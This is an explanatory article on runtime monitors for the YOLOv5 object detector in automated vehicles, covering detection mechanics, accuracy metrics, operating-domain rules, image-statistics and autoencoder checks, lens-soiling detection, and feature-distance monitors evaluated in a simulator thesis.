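# Runtime monitoring of the YOLOv5 object detector in autonomous driving

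## How YOLOv5 detects road users and how it fails without warning

Runtime monitoring means checking a machine-learning component while it runs, to catch its errors before they cause harm. The component here is YOLOv5, a neural network that finds objects in camera images. For each car, pedestrian or traffic light it detects, it outputs a rectangular box, a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once" because the network processes the whole image in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for video. In an automated vehicle, the software that brakes and steers may rely on these boxes.

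When the detector overlooks a pedestrian, the vehicle has no reliable list of pedestrians that would reveal the error. If it had one, it would hardly need the detector. A runtime monitor is a component that accepts or rejects the deployed detector's output without access to the right answer. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusually dark image or a box that vanishes from one frame to the next. The available signs depend on what YOLOv5 computes on the way from image to box.

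### From a camera frame to 25,200 candidates

YOLOv5 usually takes a square input of 640×640 pixels. To fit a camera frame of 1920×1080 pixels into that square, the software shrinks the frame to 640×360 and fills the remaining space with a uniform grey. A distant pedestrian who was 60 pixels tall in the camera image is then 20 pixels tall, and no later layer can recover the lost detail.

Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLOv5, divides the network into a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone, called CSPDarknet53, is a stack of convolutions, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to patterns. Early layers respond roughly to edges and textures, and deeper ones to larger shapes. Each stage produces a feature map, a grid of numbers in which every cell describes one patch of the image. The backbone passes three of these maps to the neck, with one cell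 for every 8, 16 and 32 pixels of the input in each direction, so a 640×640 image gives grids of 80×80, 40×40 and 20×20 cells. The 80×80 grid keeps more detail about position, while each cell of the 20×20 grid draws on a much larger part of the scene.

The neck mixes the three maps. Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained* describes one path that carries information about what an object is from the coarse grid to the fine one, and a second that carries information about where it is back from fine to coarse. After the mixing, a cell on the 80×80 grid that covers a pedestrian's shoulder also holds some context from the surrounding street.

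In the head, every cell of every grid has three anchor boxes, template rectangles whose shapes suit the objects in the training data. For each template the head outputs corrections to its position and size, an objectness value (how strongly the network's output indicates that any object is there at all) and one probability for each class. The horizontal centre x and the width w of a candidate box follow from two raw outputs t and u:

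x = s · (c + 2σ(t) − 0.5)

w = a · (2σ(u))²

Here s is the cell size in pixels (8, 16 or 32), c is the column number of the cell, a is the width of the anchor, and σ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vertical centre and the height work the same way. If both raw outputs are 0, the box sits in the middle of its cell and has the anchor's width. The centre can move up to half a cell beyond the cell's edge, and the box can grow to at most four times the anchor's width. Earlier YOLO versions had no upper limit on box size. Ultralytics added one because unbounded sizes could make training fail.

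The three grids have 6,400, 1,600 and 400 cells, 8,400 in all, and three anchors per cell make 25,200 candidates. The raw output of the small model, YOLOv5s, has the shape 1 × 25,200 × 85 for one image, according to a log printed in Ultralytics' *TFLite, ONNX, CoreML, TensorRT Export*. Each candidate is a row of 85 numbers: four for the box, one for objectness and 80 for the classes. The 80 classes come from COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs on which Ultralytics trained the released models. A developer who retrains YOLOv5 on fewer classes gets shorter rows. In a thread on the forum of the image-processing library OpenCV, *Output from cv::dnn::Net.forward() is multidimensional with yolov5*, a user's model produced rows of eight numbers, five for the box and objectness and three for classes.

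YOLOv5 always outputs 25,200 candidates, whether the image shows a crowded crossing, an empty road or only mud on the lens. A monitor therefore can't use the count to tell these images apart, and the output has no field that could mark a scene as unlike anything in the training data.

### From candidates to reported boxes

Nearly all of the candidates are useless, and two filters remove them. YOLOv5 multiplies objectness by the class probability to get a confidence score, so an objectness of 0.9 and a pedestrian probability of 0.8 give a score of 0.72. One filter then drops every candidate whose score is below a threshold.

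Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object, because neighbouring cells and anchors respond to it together. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) thins them out by keeping the box with the highest score, deleting every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeating this with the highest-scoring box still left. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

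Ultralytics' *Loading YOLOv5 from PyTorch Hub* lists a confidence threshold of 0.25, an IoU threshold of 0.45 and a maximum of 1,000 detections per image. The log in the export guide shows the same confidence and IoU thresholds for a command that set neither, so both are defaults.

The sample output that Ultralytics prints for a photograph shows how much the detections depend on these two numbers. YOLOv5s reports two persons, with scores of 0.87 and 0.62, and two ties, with scores of 0.69 and 0.29. The IoU of the two person boxes, calculated from the printed coordinates, is about 0.30, so NMS keeps both. With an IoU limit of 0.25, it would have deleted one of these boxes. The weaker tie clears the confidence threshold by less than 0.04, and a threshold of 0.30 would have removed it.

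Missing a tie is harmless, but the same filters also remove a pedestrian in the rain whose best candidate scores 0.24, and someone who walks so close behind another person that their boxes overlap by more than 0.45. The network produced a candidate for each of these people, but the planning software receives a list that neither includes them nor shows that anything was removed.

### Scoring a detector on one labelled frame

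To say how good a detector is, someone first has to draw the correct boxes by hand. Suppose that a person has done this for one street frame and marked four pedestrians and two cars. The detector reports five boxes:

| Reported class | Score | What is really there | IoU with the hand-drawn box | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.92 | Parked car | 0.85 | Yes |
| Pedestrian | 0.88 | Pedestrian at the kerb | 0.80 | Yes |
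| Pedestrian | 0.61 | Figure on a poster | none | No |
| Car | 0.55 | Moving car | 0.43 | No |
| Pedestrian | 0.40 | Pedestrian on the crossing | 0.66 | Yes |

Two pedestrians, one behind a van and one far down the road, have no box at all.

A common rule accepts a box if its class is right and its IoU with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. The box on the moving car fails this test. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the reported one is the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right, the two share 60 × 60 = 3,600 square pixels and together cover 8,400, so the IoU is 0.43.

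Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, here 3 of 6, or 0.50. Raising the confidence threshold tends to raise precision, because low-confidence boxes are more often wrong, but it lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

Mean average precision (mAP) takes the whole trade-off into account. The calculation ranks each class's boxes by score and records the precision each time a box matches another real object. The first pedestrian box is correct, so precision is 1 with one of the four pedestrians found. The second box, on the poster, is wrong. The third is correct, so two of three boxes are right and precision is 0.67 with two pedestrians found. The detector misses the other two pedestrians, which count as 0. The average over the four pedestrians is (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.42. The same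 procedure gives 0.50 for the cars. The mean over both classes, 0.46, is the frame's mAP at an IoU requirement of 0.5, usually written mAP50.

The stricter mAP50–95 averages the result over ten overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. At 0.70, for instance, the box around the pedestrian on the crossing no longer counts as a correct detection, and the frame's mAP drops to about 0.38. A real evaluation pools thousands of images, but the calculation is the same.

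On the road there are no hand-drawn boxes, so only the five detected boxes and their scores remain, and the last three columns of the table can't be filled in. Precision can't be computed because the number of correct boxes is unknown. Recall also requires the total number of pedestrians, which nobody has counted. People can label the recording weeks later and compute everything, which helps with the next version of the detector but doesn't help the vehicle decide now whether to brake.

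### Variants, speed and successors

YOLOv5 comes in five standard sizes, from n (nano) to x (extra large). PyTorch's *YOLOv5*, the model's page at the software library on which it runs, gives these figures for COCO images at 640 pixels:

| Variant | Parameters (millions) | mAP50–95 (%) | mAP50 (%) | Time on a V100 GPU (ms) | Time on a CPU (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 1.9 | 28.0 | 45.7 | 6.3 | 45 |
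| YOLOv5s | 7.2 | 37.4 | 56.8 | 6.4 | 98 |
| YOLOv5m | 21.2 | 45.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 224 |
| YOLOv5l | 46.5 | 49.0 | 67.3 | 10.1 | 430 |
| YOLOv5x | 86.7 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 12.1 | 766 |

NMS adds about one millisecond per image. A camera running at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame, so all five variants keep up on the V100, a data-centre graphics processor, and none does on the ordinary processor. In Ultralytics' export benchmarks, converting YOLOv5s to a format made for the hardware cut its time on a V100 from 10.2 to 1.9 milliseconds. A monitor has to run in the time the detector leaves.

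The accuracy columns are based on COCO, which is not a driving dataset, so they can be used to rank the variants but not to predict how many pedestrians each would miss in traffic. The command that reproduces the mAP values also uses a confidence threshold of 0.001 and an NMS limit of 0.65, while the defaults for ordinary use are 0.25 and 0.45. A pedestrian with a score of 0.10 therefore adds to the published accuracy but never appears in the detector's output at default settings.

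Glenn Jocher of Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in 2020, which makes it old by the standards of the field. Ultralytics followed it with YOLOv8 in 2023, YOLO11 in 2024 and YOLO26, whose launch it announced in January 2026. The five sizes of YOLO26 score from 40.9 to 57.5 mAP50–95 on COCO, according to Ultralytics, compared with 28.0 to 50.7 for the original YOLOv5. YOLO27 has a public preview, but Ultralytics has not yet released its weights.

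Ultralytics describes YOLOv5 as still widely used, though it recommends YOLO26 for new projects. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026) attributes the model's spread to its accessible PyTorch code for training, testing and exporting. Accessible code also helps research on monitors, because researchers need access to the model's inner layers to build monitors that read them. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, uses the small YOLOv5 in its experiments.

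Readers comparing such studies can confuse the original YOLOv5 with YOLOv5u, a set of models in Ultralytics' newer software package that combine YOLOv5's backbone with YOLOv8's head. Ultralytics lists 43.0 mAP50–95 for the small YOLOv5u model, compared with 37.4 for the original. The YOLOv5u models have no anchors and no separate objectness value, so a monitor that relies on objectness would not work with them.

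### Four failures and where they come from

The most dangerous failure in front of a moving car is probably a missed object, a real object for which the detector reports no matching box. The planning software then treats the space as free. A false detection is a reported box that matches no real object, such as the box around the figure on the poster. It can make a car brake hard for no reason, which is dangerous when another car follows closely.

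The detector can also put a box in the right place but attach the wrong class. This matters because the right response can depend on the class. In an example from *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. The box can also have the right class but the wrong position or size, as with the moving car in the example. If the vehicle uses the box to estimate distance, that estimate will be wrong too. Both kinds of error usually count twice in the statistics, as a false detection and as a missed object, so low recall may have quite different causes.

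YOLOv5 can miss people who are small in the image or partly hidden. A pedestrian who is 20 pixels tall after resizing spans two and a half cells of the finest grid and less than one cell of the coarsest. Only the head and shoulders of someone half hidden behind a van may be visible, and in a crowd, NMS may discard a person's box because it overlaps a neighbour's higher-scoring box. Fog, rain and darkness reduce the contrast that the convolutions depend on, which can push scores below the threshold. Dirt on the lens blocks part of the scene. Ferreira and colleagues group changes in weather and light with sensor defects, such as noise or displaced pixels, because they all change only how the scene appears in the image, while its content is ordinary.

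Unfamiliar content can also cause failures. Ferreira and colleagues mention a dog that crosses the road in front of a model trained on street scenes without a class for dogs. Such a model has no correct answer to give, and YOLOv5 can either report the dog as one of the classes it has or report nothing. The COCO-trained version of YOLOv5 does have a class for dogs, but a version retrained on cars, cyclists and pedestrians would not. Familiar classes can appear in unfamiliar forms too, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when all the training pictures were taken in summer. Deliberate attacks, in which someone alters an object or a road surface to mislead the network, are a separate group.

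Detectors can also make errors without any special cause. Ferreira and colleagues begin their list of threats with ordinary mistakes on data of the same kind as the training data. At the time of their survey, the best detector on COCO had an mAP of around 63% on test images drawn from the same collection as the training images.

Neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so the confidence score can't be relied on to reveal errors. In the example frame, YOLOv5 gave the poster a score of 0.61 and the real pedestrian on the crossing 0.40, so any threshold that removes the poster also removes the pedestrian.

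### What a monitor can be wrong about

A monitor can also make errors. It raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct detector output, and an error it accepts is a missed failure. Most monitors compute a risk score and reject anything that scores above a threshold, so lowering the threshold to reduce missed failures generally causes more false alarms.

Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a monitor gives a random failure a higher risk score than a random success. Suppose the detector failed on two frames, which the monitor scored 0.9 and 0.4, and succeeded on three, which it scored 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor that assigned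 scores at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Like mAP, AUROC requires labelled data, so a developer can measure it before deployment or on old recordings but not during the drive. It also does not give the number of false alarms per hour, which depends on the threshold and on how rare failures are.

There is less agreement about what a monitor should look for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three notions that researchers tend to conflate, and applies them to runway detection for landing aircraft. They also apply to road traffic. For example, a manufacturer might design a delivery vehicle for city streets, in daylight and without snow.

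These stated conditions are the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). If it starts to snow, the vehicle has left its ODD and should not carry on as before, even if YOLOv5 still detects every pedestrian. Engineers specify the ODD and can write much of it down before anyone trains a network.

A vehicle can be within its ODD and still encounter an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is an image unlike those the detector was trained on. An image of an overturned truck on a sunny day is one example, if the training images contained only upright trucks. There is no settled answer to how much an image must differ from the training data to count as OOD.

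Finally, a pedestrian in ordinary clothes steps out from behind a parked van in good light, and YOLOv5 misses her. The car is within its ODD, and the training set contains hundreds of similar scenes. But the input is outside the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which this detector is correct. Dario and colleagues take this concept from Joris Guérin and others, who argued that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. If the detector handles the overturned truck correctly, an OOD monitor that rejects the image raises a false alarm. The same monitor would accept the image with the missed pedestrian, because nothing about it is unusual.

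For safety over the next second, the model scope is roughly all that matters, but nobody can specify it in advance. Dario and colleagues concede that inputs which make a model fail are far harder to identify when they lie within both the ODD and the training distribution. Thermometers and rain sensors can measure some of the conditions that define the ODD, whereas the model scope has to be guessed from statistical traces. Even defining the model scope of an object detector requires deciding what counts as a failure. If a frame contains five correct boxes and one missed child, the answer depends on whether the monitor judges frames or individual objects, and on which objects matter to the vehicle.

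Authors do not use the labels consistently. Dario and colleagues complain that "OOD" is used loosely for both unusual inputs and model errors, and they use OMS to mean "out-of-model-scope", the inputs on which the model fails. Chen and Wang expand OMS as "Operational Model Scope", the limits within which the model works. They call their own method OOD monitoring but judge it partly by how well it tracks YOLOv5's accuracy, which makes it a model-scope monitor in Dario and colleagues' terms. Papers on "OOD monitors" may therefore address different problems, or the same problem as papers that use another label.

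Monitors are grouped here by the data they use, which is easier to establish than what their makers call them. Ferreira and colleagues do the same for monitors outside the network, which can use the detector's input, internal representation or output. For YOLOv5, a check on the camera image can run before the detector starts and works with a sealed product from a supplier. A check on feature maps needs access to the layers of the backbone or neck and must be refitted whenever the network changes. A check on the output needs only the boxes and scores, but it matters whether it gets all 25,200 candidates or just the handful that survived the threshold and NMS, since the pedestrian with a score of 0.24 appears only in the full set.

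## Checking the driving conditions and the camera image

Before YOLOv5 runs, a monitor can use the vehicle's clock, thermometer, satellite receiver and camera image to recognise some of the conditions that make the detector unreliable. These checks need no data from YOLOv5 itself.

### Driving conditions as rules

An ODD monitor compares measurements with limits that engineers wrote down in advance. For the delivery vehicle that may drive only in city streets, in daylight and without snow, part of the monitor could be a single rule:

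accept if the position is inside the approved area, the speed is at most 50 km/h and the sun is at least 6° above the horizon

The vehicle can calculate the height of the sun from the date, the time and its position. Engineers can read and test such a rule, and Dario and colleagues note that this makes it possible to verify and certify most ODD monitors. The limits may also depend on each other; for example, the speed limit may be lower while the wipers are running.

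In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested such rules on a drone that looked for people on a landing site. Its detector was YOLOv7-tiny, a later relative of YOLOv5, and mannequins stood in for the people. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera tilt of up to 10°, all within a fixed area. The team deliberately broke these limits on some of its twelve flights, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. The detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51 over all flights, compared with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.87 on the images inside the ODD.

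The rules clearly separated good conditions from bad ones, though flights at 80 metres made that fairly easy. Recall was higher because people in the rejected images were left out of the count, not because the detector found more people. A real vehicle would still have to avoid the people in those images.

Weather is harder to put into a rule. Torens and colleagues flew only in daylight and good weather, but their ODD monitor checked only height, speed, camera angle and position. The written ODD in Dario and colleagues' runway study excludes fog, rain and partly hidden runways, but their monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude because the dataset had no information on weather or light. The team also used these position and attitude rules to filter the training images, keeping 7,868 of 12,212.

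A road vehicle's sensors have similar gaps. A rain sensor measures water on a small patch of windscreen, not how far the camera can see. A temperature of 20 °C rules out snowfall, but at 1 °C it may or may not be snowing. No ordinary sensor measures glare from a wet road or how many people are hidden behind parked vans.

Much of this information is available only in the image, and it is difficult to write rules for images. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. The brightness of one camera pixel has no comparable link to safety. A monitor can instead use limits learned from the training images. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) treats learning these limits as one way of defining part of the ODD.

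### Four numbers for each image

Torens and colleagues reduce each camera image to four numbers between 0 and 1, which they chose after interviewing experts on machine perception:

- Brightness is the mean grey value of all pixels, divided by 255. Very low or high values suggest wrong exposure.
- Saturation is the mean strength of the colours, also divided by 255. Haze can lower it.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread, and stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i). Its maximum is 8 bits, when all 256 grey values are equally common, so the method divides H by 8.
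- The amount of edges is the share of pixels where a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, gives a value of at least 25 out of 255.

The developer computes these numbers for every training image and fits a beta distribution to each property. This is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to x^(a−1) · (1−x)^(b−1). One simple way to find a and b uses the mean m and the variance v of the training values:

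k = m(1 − m)/v − 1, a = m · k, b = (1 − m) · k

If the training images have a mean brightness of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then k is 23.75, a is about 10.7 and b is about 13.1. The developer then chooses how much of the curve to cut off. Dario and colleagues, who used the same four properties to check the input to YOLOv5n, give 1% as an example. Cutting 0.5% from each end puts the brightness limits at about 0.21 and 0.71.

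Now a frame arrives from a camera at dusk, with a film of water on the lens. The numbers are again illustrative:

| Property | Measurement | Value | Limits | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean grey value 61 of 255 | 0.24 | 0.21–0.71 | Yes |
| Saturation | Mean saturation 28 of 255 | 0.11 | 0.08–0.52 | Yes |
| Entropy | 6.2 of 8 bits | 0.78 | 0.71–0.97 | Yes |
| Edges | 83,000 of 2,073,600 pixels | 0.04 | 0.06–0.31 | No |

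One value outside its limits is enough, so the monitor rejects the frame.

This rule also makes false alarms add up. Each check rejects 1% of frames that are just like the training images. If the four properties varied independently, the monitor would reject 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of such frames. The properties are related, so the figure can be anywhere from 1%, if all four checks always reject the same frames, to 4%, if no two checks ever reject the same frame. At 30 frames a second, 3.9% is about 4,300 frames per hour. A rejection is a false alarm whenever YOLOv5 was right on that frame. The rejections would probably come in bursts, because neighbouring frames look alike and driving through a dark underpass can take several seconds. If each check rejected only 0.25%, the total would fall to about 1%, but the wider limits would also let more damaged images through.

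Separate limits can also miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose that brightness and entropy have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, so that brighter images usually have more contrast. A frame that is two standard deviations above average in brightness and two below in entropy would pass both checks. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average and accounts for such correlations. For this frame the distance is 6.3, compared with 2.1 for a frame that is two standard deviations above average in both. The Mahalanobis distance needs only one cut-off, so there are no separate error rates to add up.

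On their last flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape on the lens to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed about the same as on the other flights, and only the edge values differed. They were at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the clear ones. The gap is wide, but the drone flew over a fairly uniform airfield. In traffic, edge values also differ between a shopping street and an empty road through fields, which could make a blurred lens harder to recognise.

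The four numbers contain almost no information about individual objects. A pedestrian 60 pixels tall and 20 wide covers 1,200 of about two million pixels, or 0.06% of the image, so removing her would change the brightness value by less than 0.001.

### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduces the reconstruction error, for example the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. A network trained only on ordinary street scenes should reconstruct other images less accurately, so the monitor rejects images with a large error.

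*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) demonstrates the idea with a network that was trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and fails to reproduce a picture of a shoe. According to the same text, the method is useless if the network learns to copy every input unchanged.

Bouman and Heskes (2025) showed in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that even a network that can't copy everything may reproduce very unfamiliar inputs. Suppose, for example, that each input consists of two numbers, which in the training data are nearly equal and lie between 0 and 1. A linear autoencoder whose code is a single number learns to replace each pair with the nearest pair of equal numbers. It reproduces (10, 10) perfectly, although nothing like it occurred in training, but turns the only mildly unusual (0.6, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.14. Bouman and Heskes connect this theory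 to nonlinear autoencoders through experiments on tabular data and real images.

Some monitors check for unusual codes instead of large errors. In the example, such a monitor would catch (10, 10), because its code is far from all the others, but not (0.6, 0.4), which has the same code as (0.5, 0.5).

A monitor based on reconstruction error could be unreliable in thick fog. Fog turns much of the frame into a smooth grey surface, which a decoder may be able to rebuild from very little information, so the error could fall as the view gets worse. A sunny street full of leaves and shop signs is harder to rebuild, even if YOLOv5 detects every person in it. Small objects also contribute little to an error averaged over the whole image. The pedestrian-braking system SMIRK avoids this problem by applying its autoencoder only to detected pedestrians.

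### Dirt, water and glare on the lens

Dirt or water on the lens can also block a camera's view of an ordinary street. Surround-view cameras are especially exposed because, unlike a front camera, they have no windscreen to protect them. *WoodScape* (2019), a driving dataset from such cameras, has labels for opaque soiling (typically mud or dust) and transparent soiling (typically water or ice). These categories overlap, since water can also make parts of an image opaque.

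*SoilingNet* (2019) describes how a vehicle can respond to a soiling alarm by washing the lens or relying less on the software that uses the image. Unnecessary washing empties the water tank, and switching off all perception because of a little dirt discards parts of the image that may still be usable. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) therefore estimates how much dirt covers each tile of the image. With YOLOv5, the vehicle could use such a map to treat an absence of boxes in dirty tiles as unreliable and still use the detections elsewhere. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) classifies single pixels, but the labels can be inconsistent because different people may grade the same smear differently. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) reports that there are also specialised networks for sun glare.

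*VALISENS* (2025), a project on cooperative automated driving, tested on the road how a damaged or covered lens affects a YOLO-based detector. The detector's mAP was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with one partly covered by a leaf. The project also trained a classifier to recognise dirt, ice, fogging and defects of the image sensor, but the road test did not measure how many of the detector's errors the classifier would have caught.

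Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, directly compared the warning with the detector's failure. His network estimates the severity of several kinds of degradation from one image and multiplies them into a single health score, so that one severe fault dominates. If three factors are 1 and the fourth is 0.1, their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.1. On degraded versions of images from KITTI, a public driving dataset, the score had a mean error of 0.064. As the degradation increased, the warning came on average 0.47 severity units before YOLOv8 detection failed. Because this margin is measured in severity rather than time, a sudden fault, such as mud covering the lens between two frames, may leave little or no time to react.

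Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for its cameras. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA is investigating these warnings in more than 3.2 million vehicles. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system failed to recognise poor visibility in time in nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. A later update would have affected only three of the nine. These incidents show that a monitor in regular use can miss common conditions such as glare, fog and dust, although Tesla's software is not YOLOv5 and a list of crashes can't show how often the warnings worked.

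### Strange images and failing detectors

None of these monitors checks whether the detector works well on the image. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the small YOLOv8n, trained on clear daytime scenes, lost no measurable accuracy in fog, but its mAP50 fell by 24% in snow, 29% in rain and 58% at night. A monitor fitted to the same daytime images might well reject both fog and night images, although only night seriously impaired this detector. *Safety2Drive* (2025) found that snow had a serious effect in every scenario on a YOLOv5 model trained on data from the driving simulator CARLA. The detectors, the training data and the snow all differed between the two studies, so a rule that rejects snow images would not be equally useful in both.

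If a manufacturer replaces YOLOv5n with the much larger YOLOv5x, trained on the same images, the new detector will make different mistakes. The rules, the image statistics and the autoencoder will still accept and reject the same frames. In Dario and colleagues' runway test, the image-statistics monitor rejected many frames that YOLOv5n had handled correctly.

Developers can reduce this mismatch by measuring the detector's accuracy on labelled images at different levels of brightness or fog and setting the limits where accuracy drops, instead of where training images become rare. Torens and colleagues similarly propose using their monitors offline to find the limits of a detector's performance. But a monitor with such limits would still accept an ordinary, well-lit frame in which YOLOv5 misses a pedestrian.

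## Comparing the detector's internal features with its training data

Feature maps depend on the detector's weights, unlike brightness or edge counts, so a YOLOv5 model trained on city streets and one trained on motorways produce different feature maps for the same frame. A monitor that compares a frame's feature maps with those from the training images can detect frames that this particular network processes unusually.

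### A signal that YOLOv5 has already computed

YOLOv5 computes feature maps to make its detections, so the monitor can use them without recomputing them. In the small model, YOLOv5s, the coarsest backbone map has 20×20 cells with 512 numbers each, or 204,800 in all. A simple way to summarize this map is to average each of the 512 channels over the 400 cells, which gives a feature vector of 512 numbers. This takes about 200,000 additions per frame, while the detector performs billions of operations.

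Averaging discards position, so a car on the left and the same car on the right give nearly the same vector. A monitor that used all 204,800 numbers would keep the position, but a car in an unusual spot could make an ordinary street look unfamiliar. Using the whole map also requires a vector of the same length for every frame, so Chen and Wang fixed the input at 640×640 pixels. By default, YOLOv5 may pad the shorter side of an image only to a multiple of 32, so the size of the feature maps varies with the shape of the image.

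### Two ways to measure distance

The simplest monitor of this kind stores the mean μ of all feature vectors from the training images and measures how far a new vector x lies from it. The Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

d(x, μ) = √( Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² )

This formula ignores how much each feature varies across the training images. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 10. Frame A lies 5 above the mean in the first feature, and frame B lies 10 above the mean in the second. A is more unusual, because it deviates by five standard deviations, while B deviates by only one, which is common. But their Euclidean distances are 5 and 10, so the formula ranks B as more unusual.

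The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues applied to their four image properties, corrects for this:

d(x, μ) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) )

S is the covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. If the two features are uncorrelated, frame A now has a distance of 5 and frame B a distance of 1. The developer has to estimate S from the training images. For 512 features, S has 131,328 distinct entries, and estimating them is feasible with tens of thousands of images. For all 204,800 numbers in the feature map, S would have about 21 billion distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer images than features.

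Both distances work best when the training data form a single cluster around the mean. Images of city streets and country roads may well form two clusters, with the mean between them, where there are no training images. A frame that resembles neither kind of road could then lie closer to the mean than any ordinary frame. For this reason, *BAM* (2024), a paper on a different kind of feature monitor, criticises methods that assume a single centre.

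Chen and Wang considered both distances and chose Euclidean distance because it is simple and fast. It also requires no examples of images that the detector can't handle, which are hard to collect.

### YOLOv5s in a simulated city

For their thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Chen and Wang collected images from seven maps of the CARLA simulator, which include city centres, motorways and farmland. The simulator keeps track of every object, so their software could label 2,300 images in two minutes. They removed all images without a labelled object and trained YOLOv5s on the remaining 32,608. The model reached an mAP50 of 94% on ten classes, including pedestrians, cars, bicycles and traffic lights.

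The cleaning step makes sense for training a detector, but it leaves empty roads out of the mean. The monitor may therefore treat empty roads as unusual, even though real vehicles often drive on them.

Chen and Wang tried extracting features with ResNet50 (a general image classifier) and with a YOLO backbone using its published weights, but settled on the backbone of their own trained detector. The monitor then uses the same features as the detector, and an accepted frame can continue through the rest of the network without passing through the backbone again.

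They tested the monitor on images with artificial noise, which stood in for dust and stains on the camera. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel, and mosaic noise turns the image into coarse blocks. Chen and Wang applied more than 20 levels of noise to 3,000 images from each town. As irrelevant data they used COCO photographs, 500 for each class. The distances from the training data were roughly as follows:

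| Images | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Town10, a downtown map, from the training set | 180–200 |
| Town10 with noise | Slightly higher |
| Other CARLA towns | 220–260 |
| COCO photographs | 260–280 |

Even the training images have distances well above 0, because small deviations in many features add up. If 512 features each deviate from their mean by 1, the distance is √512, or about 23. A distance is therefore meaningful only when compared with the distances of ordinary images.

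For both types of noise and in every town, the distance rose and the mean IoU between the detections and the simulator's labels fell as the noise increased. Chen and Wang concluded from the histogram of distances that a threshold of about 240 would be best.

The test's design partly guaranteed the relation between distance and error, because stronger noise both alters the features more and damages the detections more. On an ordinary drive most frames are clean, and the monitor would have to pick out the clean frames in which YOLOv5 misses someone. The noise test can't show whether those frames have larger distances than the others. The same distance can also correspond to quite different error rates, since the curves differed between towns and Gaussian noise generally reduced the IoU more than mosaic noise, especially at small distances.

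Chen and Wang chose the threshold from the same histogram it was supposed to divide, instead of setting it on one set of images and testing it on another. Clean images from other towns fall on both sides of the threshold. Chen and Wang count these towns as out-of-distribution, although they say the training set covered seven maps. They also count the noisy Town10 images as in-distribution, although the noise made the detector fail.

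The COCO photographs are an easy test because they differ from rendered CARLA scenes in almost every respect, including texture and light. A large distance from the training data may reflect only the difference between photographs and computer graphics, so it is poor evidence that the monitor would flag a deer on a simulated road. Some of the photographs are also relevant to driving, since COCO's classes include cars, buses and people.

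Chen and Wang then applied the monitor to noisy images with distances between 235 and 245. The mean IoU was 0.0284 for all of these images and 0.0354 without the ones the monitor flagged. They describe this as a 24.6% improvement, which is an absolute gain of 0.007. The gain comes from leaving out the worst images, since the monitor doesn't improve any bounding box.

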